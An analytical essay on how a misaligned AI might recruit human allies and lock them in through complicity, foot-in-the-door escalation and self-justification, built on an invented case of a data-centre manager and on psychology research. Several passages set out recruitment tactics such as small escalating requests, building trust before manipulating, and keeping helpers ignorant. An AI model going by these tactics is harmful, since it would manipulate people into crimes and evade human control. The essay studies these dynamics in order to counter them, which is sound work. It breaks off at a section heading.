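# How complicity, sunk costs and escalating commitment bind the human allies of a misaligned AI, and whether they could be won back

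## What it means for a past act to lock an ally in

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A recruited ally is a person who acts for such an AI, whether it has deceived, paid, threatened or convinced them.

The idea that an AI might need human helpers comes from the literature on loss of control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world, and on human industry for its energy and hardware. People also hold authority. In a steeply hierarchical government or company, an AI need only influence the leaders, who then direct everyone below them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks compiled from earlier studies, adds that a misaligned system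 might coerce people into giving it access to resources and weapons.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, distinguishes two ways an AI could get such help, soft power (appeal, prestige, friendly persuasion) and hard power (violence, threats, economic coercion). Paying people may be simpler than either. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform where an AI agent can post paid jobs for people, such as photographing a site or delivering an item.

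People have long suspected that helpers who have committed a crime cannot leave as easily as those who have only run an errand, if they can leave at all. Three questions remain open: whether this is true, whether it would be true of someone working for an AI, and whether anyone could win such a person back. An invented case makes them easier to discuss.

Dana, an operations manager at a data centre, passes a staff rota to an online contact in month 1. In month 3 she takes money from the same contact to ignore a rule. In month 5 she learns that the requests come from an AI. She carries on, and in month 6 she signs a safety report she knows is false. In month 9 a technician dies as a result. Dana now has a far stronger moral reason to stop than she had in month 1, but she may be less likely to stop because of what she has already done.

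### Complicity

Most people would call Dana complicit in the technician's death, but philosophers disagree about what makes that true. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together go beyond complicity, because they are co-principals and each bears full responsibility for the outcome. Someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may not be complicit, since a pardon contributes nothing to the deed.

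*Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) takes two minimum conditions for complicity from Lepora and Goodin's book. First, the act must contribute causally to the wrong and be neither involuntary nor accidental. Second, the helper must have believed, or had good reason to believe, that the other party was committing or planning a wrong and that the act would contribute to it. Dana's rota meets the first condition and probably fails the second, unless the request was so odd that she ought to have wondered. The money in month 3 is harder to excuse, because people seldom have innocent reasons for paying a stranger to overlook a rule. The false report meets both conditions.

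Dana contributed by signing the safety report, even if the AI would have found another manager to sign it. Katz argues that a person can contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it. If a measure needs three votes and four people vote for it, no single vote was necessary, but each of the four helped to pass it. Katz concedes that some contributions are so small that it is hard to say why they matter morally, but a signature on a safety report is not that small.

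The central principle of Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* is that people are accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally participate, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). One of his examples is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes Defense Department money to develop a technology that will probably go into weapons. Miriam protests that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work can only be understood as part of the larger project, so she has accepted a share in it, even if she tells herself otherwise.

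Pauer-Studer thinks this leans too heavily on psychology. Some people rationalise so well that they feel no strain between what they do and how they describe it. She would instead ask whether the description is coherent, given the practices of the person's organisation. Her objection implies that a person can be complicit without feeling complicit, and some of the mechanisms that might hold Dana in place depend on that feeling.

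Causal contribution, knowledge and shared intention can thus come apart, and a formula shows how. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the pair's framework, gives it as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame a helper deserves. RF is the helper's responsibility, which depends on how voluntary the act was and on what the helper knew. BF is the badness of the main wrong, CF is the size of the contribution, and SP is the degree to which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over money under coercion has contributed to a robbery, but RF is zero, so the blame is zero too. A helper who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose at all can still deserve a good deal of blame through the first term. Dana is such a helper in month 6, since she wishes nobody harm and may not care about the AI's aims.

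Lepora and Goodin's helper assists in *someone else's* wrongdoing, which raises a particular difficulty when that someone else is an AI. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI cannot have criminal intent. Krook imagines an AI agent that splits a terrorist attack into errands. One contractor buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack and a third rents storage, and none of them knows what the others are doing. English law would normally treat such people as innocent agents and the planner as the principal offender, but here the planner is software, which no court can try. Of the twenty combinations of actor and scenario that Krook works through, Help Net Security counts one that produces direct criminal liability under existing law, ten that do so only if the person had a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness, and nine that produce none.

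Complicity means having contributed to a wrong in a way that makes one answerable for it. A workable definition should not depend on whether software can be guilty, and this one covers Dana's false report even if the AI behind the request is answerable for nothing.

### Locks, and how selection imitates them

A lock exists when a person's past acts for a cause make them less likely to defect from it. Defecting means no longer serving the cause, whether or not the person also helps its opponents.

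The phrase "than it would otherwise be" compares Dana, who signed, with the same Dana in the same circumstances had she refused. Let *p*₁ be the probability that she defects in the three months after signing, and *p*₀ the probability that she would have defected in those months had she not signed. The signature locks her in if *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₀, and the difference *p*₀ − *p*₁ is the strength of the lock. Signing could also sicken her so much that she goes to the police, in which case *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀ and the act has driven her out. A recruiter who presses for a serious crime runs that risk.

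Much of what keeps people loyal is not a lock in this sense, because it doesn't depend on anything they have done. Dana may stay because the money is good, because she believed in the AI's project from the start, or because someone has threatened her sister. A threat to send the false report to the police does depend on her past act, since it would have no force if she had never signed the report.

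Nobody can observe both *p*₁ and *p*₀ for one person. Researchers can usually observe that people who committed crimes for a cause stayed with it longer than people who did not. Selection can produce that pattern even if the crimes locked nobody in, because committed people are more willing both to act and to stay. Suppose 100 recruits, half of them committed and half lukewarm, are each asked to commit a crime, and 80% of the committed and 20% of the lukewarm agree. Suppose also that the crime changes nobody, so that a year later 90% of the committed and 30% of the lukewarm are still serving, whether or not they agreed. These invented figures give the following result.

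| | Committed | Lukewarm | Still serving after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed the crime | 40 | 10 | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Refused | 10 | 40 | 21 of 50 (42%) |

The crime had no effect by construction, but an observer could easily mistake the 36-percentage-point gap for proof that crime binds people.

Selection can also arise because recruiters give serious tasks to people who already look reliable. People who leave early have less time to be asked to do anything terrible, so a long record of crimes may simply reflect long service. An AI that recruited carefully would make the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues observe that some people are harder to persuade than others, that a failed attempt may leak part of the plan, and that a rogue AI could lower this risk by building trust before it began to manipulate anyone. Such an AI would ask for a false report from the manager who had already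 passed on the rota and taken the money, so her later loyalty would be weak evidence that making the report had changed her.

Better evidence comes from situations in which something other than willingness decides who acts. An experimenter can assign acts at random, but only small ones. A commander may force recruits to take part in an atrocity regardless of their views. Those recruits did not select themselves, though the commander may still have chosen whom to force. A forced act may also affect people differently from a chosen one, because they can truthfully say they had no choice.

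If Dana stays because she was always inclined to, stopping her from signing the report would have prevented a death but would not have made her any readier to leave, and an offer of immunity in month 10 would change little. If she stays because she signed the report, it would have been much easier to reach her in the weeks before month 6, and undoing the report's effect on her may be enough to release her. Both reasons can apply to the same person in different proportions.

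### Three kinds of lock

Locks differ in what the past act changes. It may change what Dana believes. After signing, she may come to think that the safety rule was pointless, or that the AI's project is worth some risk, because these thoughts make the signature easier to live with. It may change how she sees herself, so that she becomes, in her own mind, one of the AI's people or someone who has gone too far to return to ordinary life. Or it may change what she would face if she left, such as prosecution, the loss of her career, and a meeting with the technician's family.

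Two hypothetical cases help to tell these apart. Suppose a prosecutor promises Dana complete immunity and secrecy, and she trusts the promise. She should stop fearing the consequences, but her beliefs and her picture of herself should stay the same. Suppose instead that a friend proves to her that the AI's project is a disaster. Her beliefs may change, but she would still face prison. Real cases will be mixed, and one kind can strengthen another, as when fear of prison gives Dana a motive to believe that the AI will win.

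The kinds of lock-in also differ in how much the ally has to know. Krook's fertiliser buyer has no crime to justify and no reason to see himself as an accomplice, so his errand can hardly bind him while he stays ignorant. A recruiter can keep helpers ignorant, which makes them easier to recruit and leaves them little to betray, but then nothing they have done ties them to the cause. Helpers who know what they are doing may be tied to it, but they can also inform on the recruiter.

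An ally who acted in ignorance may later learn the truth, however, and the old act can then bind her in a way it did not at the time. The rota was a trivial favour in month 1. In month 5 Dana learns who wanted it, and from then on she might have to explain it to an investigator. The law might well excuse her, but when she considers leaving she will weigh what she expects to face, and a recruiter has every reason to let her expect the worst.

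### What winning back would mean

Winning an ally back can mean getting the person to stop helping, to cooperate with the authorities, or to repudiate the cause. A person can do any one of these without the others. Dana could stop answering messages and tell nobody. She could give evidence in return for a lighter sentence while still thinking that the AI was right. Or she could repudiate the cause as monstrous but keep signing reports out of fear.

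Whether stopping, cooperation or repudiation matters most depends on the purpose. Stopping is enough to prevent Dana's next false report. Finding the AI's other helpers takes cooperation, which fear of consequences should deter most, because Dana cannot say much about the AI without saying what she did for it. Repudiation is the hardest to verify, since someone who hopes for mercy has good reason to profess it.

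### Where the evidence comes from

A short search of news reports up to early October 2026 found no documented case of a person knowingly committing a serious crime for a misaligned AI. This is weak evidence that there has been none, since an ally who was still loyal or frightened would have kept quiet. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) describes incidents in 2026 in which AI systems broke into other organisations directly. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that an agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, which made the maintainer a target rather than an accomplice.

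The nearest case is an allegation in a lawsuit, reported in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026). The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges that his son came to believe that Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. According to the suit, Gemini guided Gavalas on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" there, and he went to the area with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck, which never appeared. No attack took place, and he killed himself a few days later. Google responded that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that the chatbot had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. Even if a court accepts every allegation, the case would show only that a chatbot can send a vulnerable person on a dangerous errand, not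 that having committed a crime binds anyone, because no crime was completed.

The English case of Chail, which Help Net Security recounts, did involve a crime. In 2021, encouraged by a Replika companion chatbot, he went to Windsor Castle and tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The judge who sentenced him agreed that the chatbot had influenced a vulnerable man, but noted that he had intended to kill before the conversations began. This is another example of the selection problem, because he was already committed when he started talking to the chatbot.

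Nearly all the evidence on locks therefore comes from people who served human causes (rebels, gang members, spies) and from volunteers in psychology laboratories. The rebels, gang members and spies had human leaders and comrades whom they could come to love, hate or fear. Dana's recruiter is a computer program, and she may never meet another of its allies, so applying a finding about rebels to her requires a separate argument.

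## Small requests that lead to large ones

Dana's rota was the sort of favour people do for a stranger without much thought. People are more likely to grant a large request after granting a small one, which is called the foot-in-the-door effect, after door-to-door salesmen. A recruiter who could rely on this effect would never have to ask a newcomer for anything shocking.

### The soap survey and the lawn sign

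Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments in 1966, in *Compliance Without Pressure*. In one of them, a man phoned women in Palo Alto, California, said he was from a consumers' group, and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again and asked them to let five or six men into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every product. Of these women, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call. He asked a third group whether they would answer his questions but did not go on to ask them, and 33% later agreed to the search. In a fourth group he only introduced himself on the first call, and 28% later agreed, so knowing the caller made little difference.

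In the other experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Of those approached for the first time, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked by a different researcher two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. For other householders, the first request had been about another subject (keeping California beautiful), for another kind of act (signing a petition), or both. Just under half of each of these groups agreed to the lawn sign.

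Chance decided who received the first request, so selection cannot explain these gaps. In the soap survey, about a third of the women refused to answer the questions, and none of them later agreed to the search, while roughly 80% of those who answered did. Comparing these two groups would greatly overstate the effect of the call, which raised agreement from 22% to 53%.

Later researchers could not get effects of that size. Beaman and colleagues pooled the first fifteen years of studies in 1983, and Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon published a second meta-analysis in 1984. The average correlation between receiving the small request and granting the large one was somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. If half of the people asked agree to the large request, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55% of those who first received the small request agree, against 45% of those who didn't. A correlation of 0.2 means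 60% against 40%. Freedman and Fraser's best results correspond to about 0.3 for the soap survey and 0.6 for the lawn sign. In nearly half of the studies in Beaman's analysis, the small request made no difference or lowered compliance.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a direct replication in two countries, reports even weaker evidence for the tactic. In 2003, making a small request first increased compliance with a larger one in Ukraine but not in Poland. Ten years later it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less compliant overall. A short search found no preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. The effect is probably real but modest, and it seems to depend on how people in a given place and decade treat requests from strangers.

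### Why a small favour might matter

The best-known explanation is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. Bem proposed that people often infer their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, by looking at what they have done and whether the circumstances explain it. A woman who has answered a stranger's questions, unpaid and under no pressure, may conclude that she is the kind of person who helps with such things, and so be more likely to agree to a larger request. A good outside reason should prevent this inference. If she had been paid, for example, the money would explain why she helped, and she would not need to draw any conclusion about her character.

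The lawn sign result fits Bem's theory well. Signing a petition about California's beauty made people more willing to display a road safety sign for a different researcher, so the first request had changed something broader than their loyalty to a cause or a person. This makes it harder to explain allegiance by foot-in-the-door, because if the rota made Dana more helpful in general, it also made her more helpful to the police.

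*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviewed the rival explanations, which include a wish to be consistent, a sense of commitment, conformity to what others seem to do, and reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be limiting their freedom. It concluded that each can affect compliance and that their combined effects explain the results. Some may raise compliance while others lower it, which would explain why the tactic so often fails. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied both the delay between the requests and the person making them. The small request raised compliance except when the same person made the larger request immediately afterwards. In that case, people agreed less often than those who had heard only the large request. Self-perception theory does not easily explain this, since people who have just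 been helpful should find it easiest to think of themselves as helpful. They may have felt that they had already helped enough.

The tactic also seems to work when a chatbot makes the requests. *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2021) reports a randomised online experiment in which a customer-service chatbot asked users for feedback. Users complied more often if the chatbot had first made a smaller request, and also if it expressed itself in a more human way. The chatbot was much cruder than current ones, though, and giving feedback takes a few minutes and wrongs nobody.

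### Thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's obedience studies tested the same gradual approach with real moral stakes. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what they thought was memory research at Yale. Each man taught word pairs to a "learner" in the next room, who was in fact Milgram's accomplice. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give an electric shock and then move one switch higher. The generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX" over the last two. The shocks were fake, but nearly all the teachers believed they were real. When Milgram asked them afterwards to rate how painful the last few shocks had been, on a scale up to 14 ("extremely painful"), the average answer was 13.42.

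Milgram asked fourteen psychology students at Yale to predict how many people in a hundred would continue to the highest shock, and their average guess was 1.2. Of the 40 men in the experiment, 26 (65%) did. Each had been told that he could keep his $4.50 whatever happened, so money did not keep them there. The experimenter threatened no one. If a man balked, the experimenter worked through four scripted prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if he still refused after the fourth.

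One explanation is that the steps are small. A man who has just given a 285-volt shock has no obvious reason to refuse to give one of 300 volts, because almost any objection to the next shock applies equally to the last. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram argued that to stop, the teacher must therefore admit to himself that what he has done so far was bad, whereas continuing reassures him that it was all right.

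The figures from 1963 support this only in part. All 40 men pressed the first twenty switches. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and five men refused to press the next switch. He pounded again at 315 volts, and four more refused. After that he was silent, and only five men dropped out over the remaining eight switches. Nine of the fourteen refusals came directly after the pounding. The voltage rose by the same amount at every step, so its rise cannot explain why the men stopped where they did.

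Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, found a similar pattern in eight Milgram studies where the learner could be heard. The learner first asked to be released at 150 volts, and in all eight studies participants were most likely to refuse at that point. The step up to 150 volts was no larger than any other, but every shock after it went to a man who had withdrawn his consent. In studies where more people refused at 150 volts, fewer obeyed to the end, and refusals at no other voltage showed this relationship. The learner's growing expressions of pain were not associated with refusal. Packer suggests that the people who stopped thought the learner's right to end the experiment outweighed the experimenter's orders.

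Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts may have kept going because they were more obedient from the start, rather than because passing that point changed them. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped his own version of the experiment at 150 volts to protect his 70 participants, because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past that point had gone all the way. (A slightly smaller share of people were ready to continue in 2006 than in the 1960s.) In the experiment that Burger copied, seven of the 40 participants had dropped out by then, presumably those most inclined to refuse. Of the 33 who remained, 26 finished, so the 79% could result from selection alone, as in Dana's case.

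Milgram's design also lacks the comparison that made the soap survey informative. Every teacher started at 15 volts, and no group had to begin with a severe shock, so nobody can tell how much the small steps contributed. The closest evidence comes from his variations on the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum. The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram’s shocking obedience experiments* describes an analysis of the same 21 conditions, in which the strongest influence was whether the experimenter directed the teacher to keep raising the shocks. When teachers could choose the level themselves, very few reached the top. Evidently, giving a small shock was not enough to lead teachers to severe ones without the experimenter's continued direction.

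### Followers of a project

Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher doubt that obedience is the right word for this behavior. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* refers to their account, in which the teachers carried on because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific project. Haslam and Reicher call this engaged followership. With a colleague, they asked psychologists and students to judge how far 15 of Milgram's conditions would each lead a teacher to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in the conditions where the raters expected teachers to identify with the experimenter. The psychologists may have known which conditions had produced high obedience, so this is suggestive at best.

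Responses to the prods give the account firmer support. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to the value of the research, whereas "You have no other choice" is a plain order. If people were simply obeying, the order should have worked at least as well. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter in an open psychology textbook, reports that people complied less as the prods became more forceful. But teachers heard the later prods only after resisting the earlier ones, so the plain order always went to the people who were already most reluctant.

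Engaged followership and the small steps can both be true. The project gives people a reason to continue, and the steps deprive them of an obvious place to stop. Neither requires them to be at ease with what they are doing, and Milgram's men plainly were not. They sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and fourteen of them had fits of nervous laughter. This counts against self-perception as the main explanation. Men who had inferred from their own behaviour that they were the shocking kind would have been calmer. (Whether people come to approve of a harm after they have done it is a separate question, which belongs with self-justification.)

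### When refusing the next step condemns the last

Foot-in-the-door experiments measure whether people agree to a new request when they can refuse without consequence. The householders in Palo Alto were asked to put up a sign, and none of them had to leave anything. The experiment therefore bears on how people join a cause, but it cannot show whether they would have stayed with one that had begun to disgust them.

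Past steps make the next one harder to refuse only if refusing would mean condemning them. Suppose Dana thinks a request is wrong. If her reason also applies to what she did last time, refusing means admitting she was wrong then, and she can avoid the admission by going on. If it applies only to the new request, she can stop and keep her good opinion of herself. In Milgram's obedience experiment, the teacher's reasons for stopping also applied to the shocks he had already given, until the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts. The teacher could then say that he had been willing to shock a volunteer but not a man who wanted to get out.

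Dana was in the second position in month 3. Passing on a rota is a small indiscretion, while taking money to ignore a rule is bribery. She could have turned down the money without thinking any worse of having passed on the rota, so that first favor is unlikely to have locked her in, though it may have made her somewhat more likely to say yes. If 20% of managers like her would take such a bribe from a stranger, a correlation of 0.1 would imply about 29% among those who had first passed on a rota, and 0.2 would imply about 38%. These figures are invented, and probably too high, because they assume that an effect found with surveys and lawn signs carries over to bribery and lasts two months, when Freedman and Fraser waited two weeks at most.

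Receiving the rota was useful to the recruiter in any case, because it showed that Dana answered messages, did not report odd requests, and had access to internal documents.

Her position after month 3 was different. If the contact had then offered money to overlook a second, similar rule, she could not have called it corrupt without saying the same of the first. A recruiter who wants to bind people should therefore prefer many similar steps to a few large ones. But a longer series takes more time and leaves more chances for something to go wrong, such as a colleague asking questions or an accident that shows what the rule was for. The money can also weaken Dana's tie to the contact, because it lets her tell herself that she did it for the cash and owes the contact nothing. She is still left with an act she would have to condemn, but without much reason to think of herself as a supporter.

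### Interrupting the sequence

Since the teachers tended to stop when the nature of the act changed, making such changes visible should help. If a technician asked Dana directly not to sign off an unsafe system, that would prompt her to stop in roughly the way the learner's protest did at 150 volts. Her discovery in month 5 that she had been working for an AI might have done the same, since it gave her a new reason to stop. She could have said, truthfully, that she would never have passed on the rota had she known. She carried on anyway, which suggests that something besides the small steps was holding her by then, or that she was among those who would have carried on regardless.

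Dissent may help, but the evidence is mixed. The Conversation reports that obedience in Milgram's variations was significantly lower when the experimenters disagreed with each other, or when others supported disobedience. However, Miller (2009) notes in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* that a confederate who refused to continue did not significantly reduce obedience in Burger's replication. This may be because Milgram used two defiant teachers and Burger used one. A single colleague who declines the same favour may not be enough to stop Dana.

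Distance should help more, at least early on. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the teachers went on to the highest shock, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. Dana's contact was never in the room, so in the first three months she could have ignored a message or sent an out-of-date rota without anyone standing over her to insist.

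## Self-justification after a harmful act

By the end of month 6 Dana has signed a safety report she knows is false. She also thinks of herself as an honest person who looks after her staff. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts clash in this way, and that they try to make the thoughts fit. If he was right, signing the report gives Dana a motive to believe whatever makes signing it seem acceptable, and some of those beliefs would keep her working for the AI.

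### From a clash of thoughts to a new belief

Festinger thought that the discomfort grows with the importance of the clashing thoughts and shrinks with the number of good reasons a person has for what she did. Psychologists often write this as a ratio:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

D is the combined importance of the thoughts that conflict with the act, and C is the combined importance of the thoughts that support it. Suppose Dana's belief in her own honesty and her worry about the technicians add up to 6, and her only reason for signing, a wish to avoid trouble, counts for 2. The ratio D/(D + C) is then 6/8, or 0.75. If her reason had instead been a death threat that counted for 18, the ratio would be 6/24, or 0.25. Nobody can measure such weights, but the formula shows why excuses matter so much in this theory, since they raise C and so lower the ratio.

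Dana cannot unsign the report, so she has to change something else. She may change her mind about the safety rule or the AI's project. After the technician's death, she may tell herself that he was careless, that she had no real choice, or that one signature among hundreds hardly counts. She could also stop, admit what she did, and see herself as honest again. Only this last course would lead her away from the AI. Festinger suggested that people change whatever resists change least, but that is hard to know in advance, so his theory does not predict which course she will choose.

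A changed belief would help to lock her in, and it would also make the next false report easier to sign.

### A dollar for a lie

In the best-known test of the theory, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), male Stanford students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, putting spools on a tray and then turning 48 pegs a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenter then asked some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable, and offered half of these men $1 and the other half $20 (more than $200 today). Later, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked each man how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

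Each group had 20 men. The men who had not lied gave an average rating of −0.45, those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted that people would like the task more after the smaller payment. A man paid $20 knows why he lied, so the lie need not trouble him much. A man paid $1 has told a stranger something false for almost nothing, and he can feel better about it by deciding that the pegs were not so dull after all. On this reasoning, a recruiter who wants believers should pay as little as people will accept, and the money Dana took in month 3 would have made her less likely to change her opinions.

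Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 of their original 71 students, including some who had refused the money or told the next participant the truth. Researchers long excluded such participants, which can produce a false result. People with the firmest views are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change their minds, so dropping them leaves a group whose views change more easily.

### The test in 39 laboratories

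This kind of experiment, in which psychologists get people to act against their own views and then measure those views, is called induced compliance. From the late 1960s, most of these experiments varied how free people were to refuse instead of how much they were paid. People who could have refused should change their views more, because they can't excuse the act by saying they only followed instructions.

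Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based it on a 1983 experiment that had only ten students in each group and found an implausibly large effect. For the new study, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 entered the main analysis. Most heard that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. The experimenter told some students to write arguments for the rise. Others wrote such arguments after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. The rest, who could also refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into.

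| Average rating | Argued for the rise, free to refuse | Argued for the rise, told to write | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |
| Supported the rise afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

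Freedom to refuse made no difference to students' support for higher fees. The gap between those who could refuse and those who followed instructions was 0.03 of a standard deviation, in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Arguing for the rise left students about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable to it than writing about something else did, though they remained firmly against it. The students who wrote about other policies also softened a little, perhaps because almost everyone had started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to move except upwards.

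It is less clear why writing the arguments changed opinions. The students who argued for the rise felt more conflicted than the others, which Festinger's theory predicts but Bem's self-perception theory does not. But they may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Vaidis and colleagues also found that, among students free to refuse, those who had felt most uncomfortable favoured the rise least. This is the opposite of what one might expect if discomfort drives people to change their minds, though students who had already changed their minds may have remembered less discomfort.

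### What the critics said

The dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who followed instructions had still felt somewhat free. Their average rating was 4.44, near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt responsible for what they wrote. The two researchers also suspected that the pandemic had given students another explanation for any tension, that the essays were too long, and that an unrelated task at the start had made the fees seem less important.

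In their reply, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the replicators found nine earlier studies that had been reported as supporting the theory although the group without a choice had felt even freer. They added that if a short preliminary task can abolish the effect, the effect should rarely appear in ordinary life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something. They also reviewed 103 earlier experiments of the same type and found that the average group had about 17 people, while detecting an effect of ordinary size for social psychology takes about 86. None of the experiments was preregistered.

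The reply makes it hard to keep trusting the older experiments. It does not fully refute the point about freedom, because the replication compared students who felt quite free with students who felt half free, and none of them faced anything like a threat.

Another commentary on the same data, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer and colleagues, 2024), analysed how free the students said they had felt rather than which instructions they had received. Students who argued for higher fees moved towards that position only if they reported a high degree of freedom. This is what the theory requires, but Sleegers and colleagues point out that the analysis was exploratory and that a third factor could explain the result. A student who detests higher fees may both feel pushed into writing and refuse to change their mind afterwards, so the selection problem arises here too, through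 stubbornness rather than commitment.

### The flood that did not come

*When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the classic study of people who, unlike students writing about fees, had given up a great deal. The three men and their paid observers had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who claimed to receive messages from aliens. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. When neither came, according to the book, the believers became more convinced and began to seek converts, though they had previously avoided publicity.

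Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this account with Festinger's papers, including some that an archive had only recently opened. The group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. It had sent announcements to editors, planned a book, and pressed its message on visiting teenagers. After the failure, the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled contain no defense of the prediction.

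The observers also helped produce the behavior they recorded. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he told Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, that his faith was weakening, and begged him for reassurance. Laughead answered that he had "cut every bridge" and could not "afford to doubt". He may have said this because a man he revered needed reassurance, though it also sounds like someone locked in by past sacrifices. After Riecken came back into the house and announced that his doubts were gone, Martin wrote the message that explained away the failure.

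I think most readers would agree that the archive discredits the book's main claim, though it leaves more of the theory intact than Kelly allows. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was the believers' spirits that had been lifted. Kelly counts this as backtracking, but reinterpreting a failed prediction is also a way to reduce dissonance. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted, and both went on working with Martin on messages from space. They gave up the predicted date but kept their wider belief. An ally of an AI might likewise admit that one operation was a mistake and remain loyal.

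Evidence from other failed prophecies also counts against Festinger's account. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which disappointment weakened recruitment or conviction. Kelly also argues that scholars have overestimated how often such movements survive, because those that died out are harder to find.

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, adds evidence from outside the laboratory that military conscription does not make people justify their service, and that harsher hazing in student fraternities is not associated with greater solidarity. The hazing finding is harder for dissonance theory to explain, because students choose to join and should want to believe that the ordeal was worthwhile. Conscripts can explain their service by the fact that they were forced into it, so Festinger would not have expected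 their attitudes to change much.

### Thinking worse of the victim

These people may not have hurt anyone, but Dana's report contributed to a death. A few experiments looked at what people think of someone they have just harmed.

Keith Davis and Edward Jones (1960) had students tell another young man, who was secretly working with the experimenters, that they found him shallow and dull. Students who had freely agreed to do this, and who did not expect to meet him afterwards and explain, came to like him less. Those who expected a chance to take it back had less need to find fault with him. In an experiment by David Glass (1964), students gave electric shocks to another student after receiving false results from a personality test. Students who had received flattering results and felt free to refuse lowered their opinion of the victim most. Those who thought poorly of themselves apparently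 had less self-esteem to defend.

On this evidence, Dana's good opinion of herself puts her at risk of self-justification. She might look for signs that the technician had ignored procedures, and the more she found, the less reason she would see to break with the AI. But both experiments are small and date from the period whose methods Sleegers and colleagues criticise. Their audit covered essay-writing experiments, so it neither confirms nor refutes these two, but it is a good reason not to rely on them heavily.

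Dana can never explain herself to the technician, but she could still speak to his family or to an inquiry. If the Davis and Jones result holds, expecting to do so might reduce her need to think badly of him. It might equally frighten her into silence.

### Killing woodlice, and fighting for a rebel army

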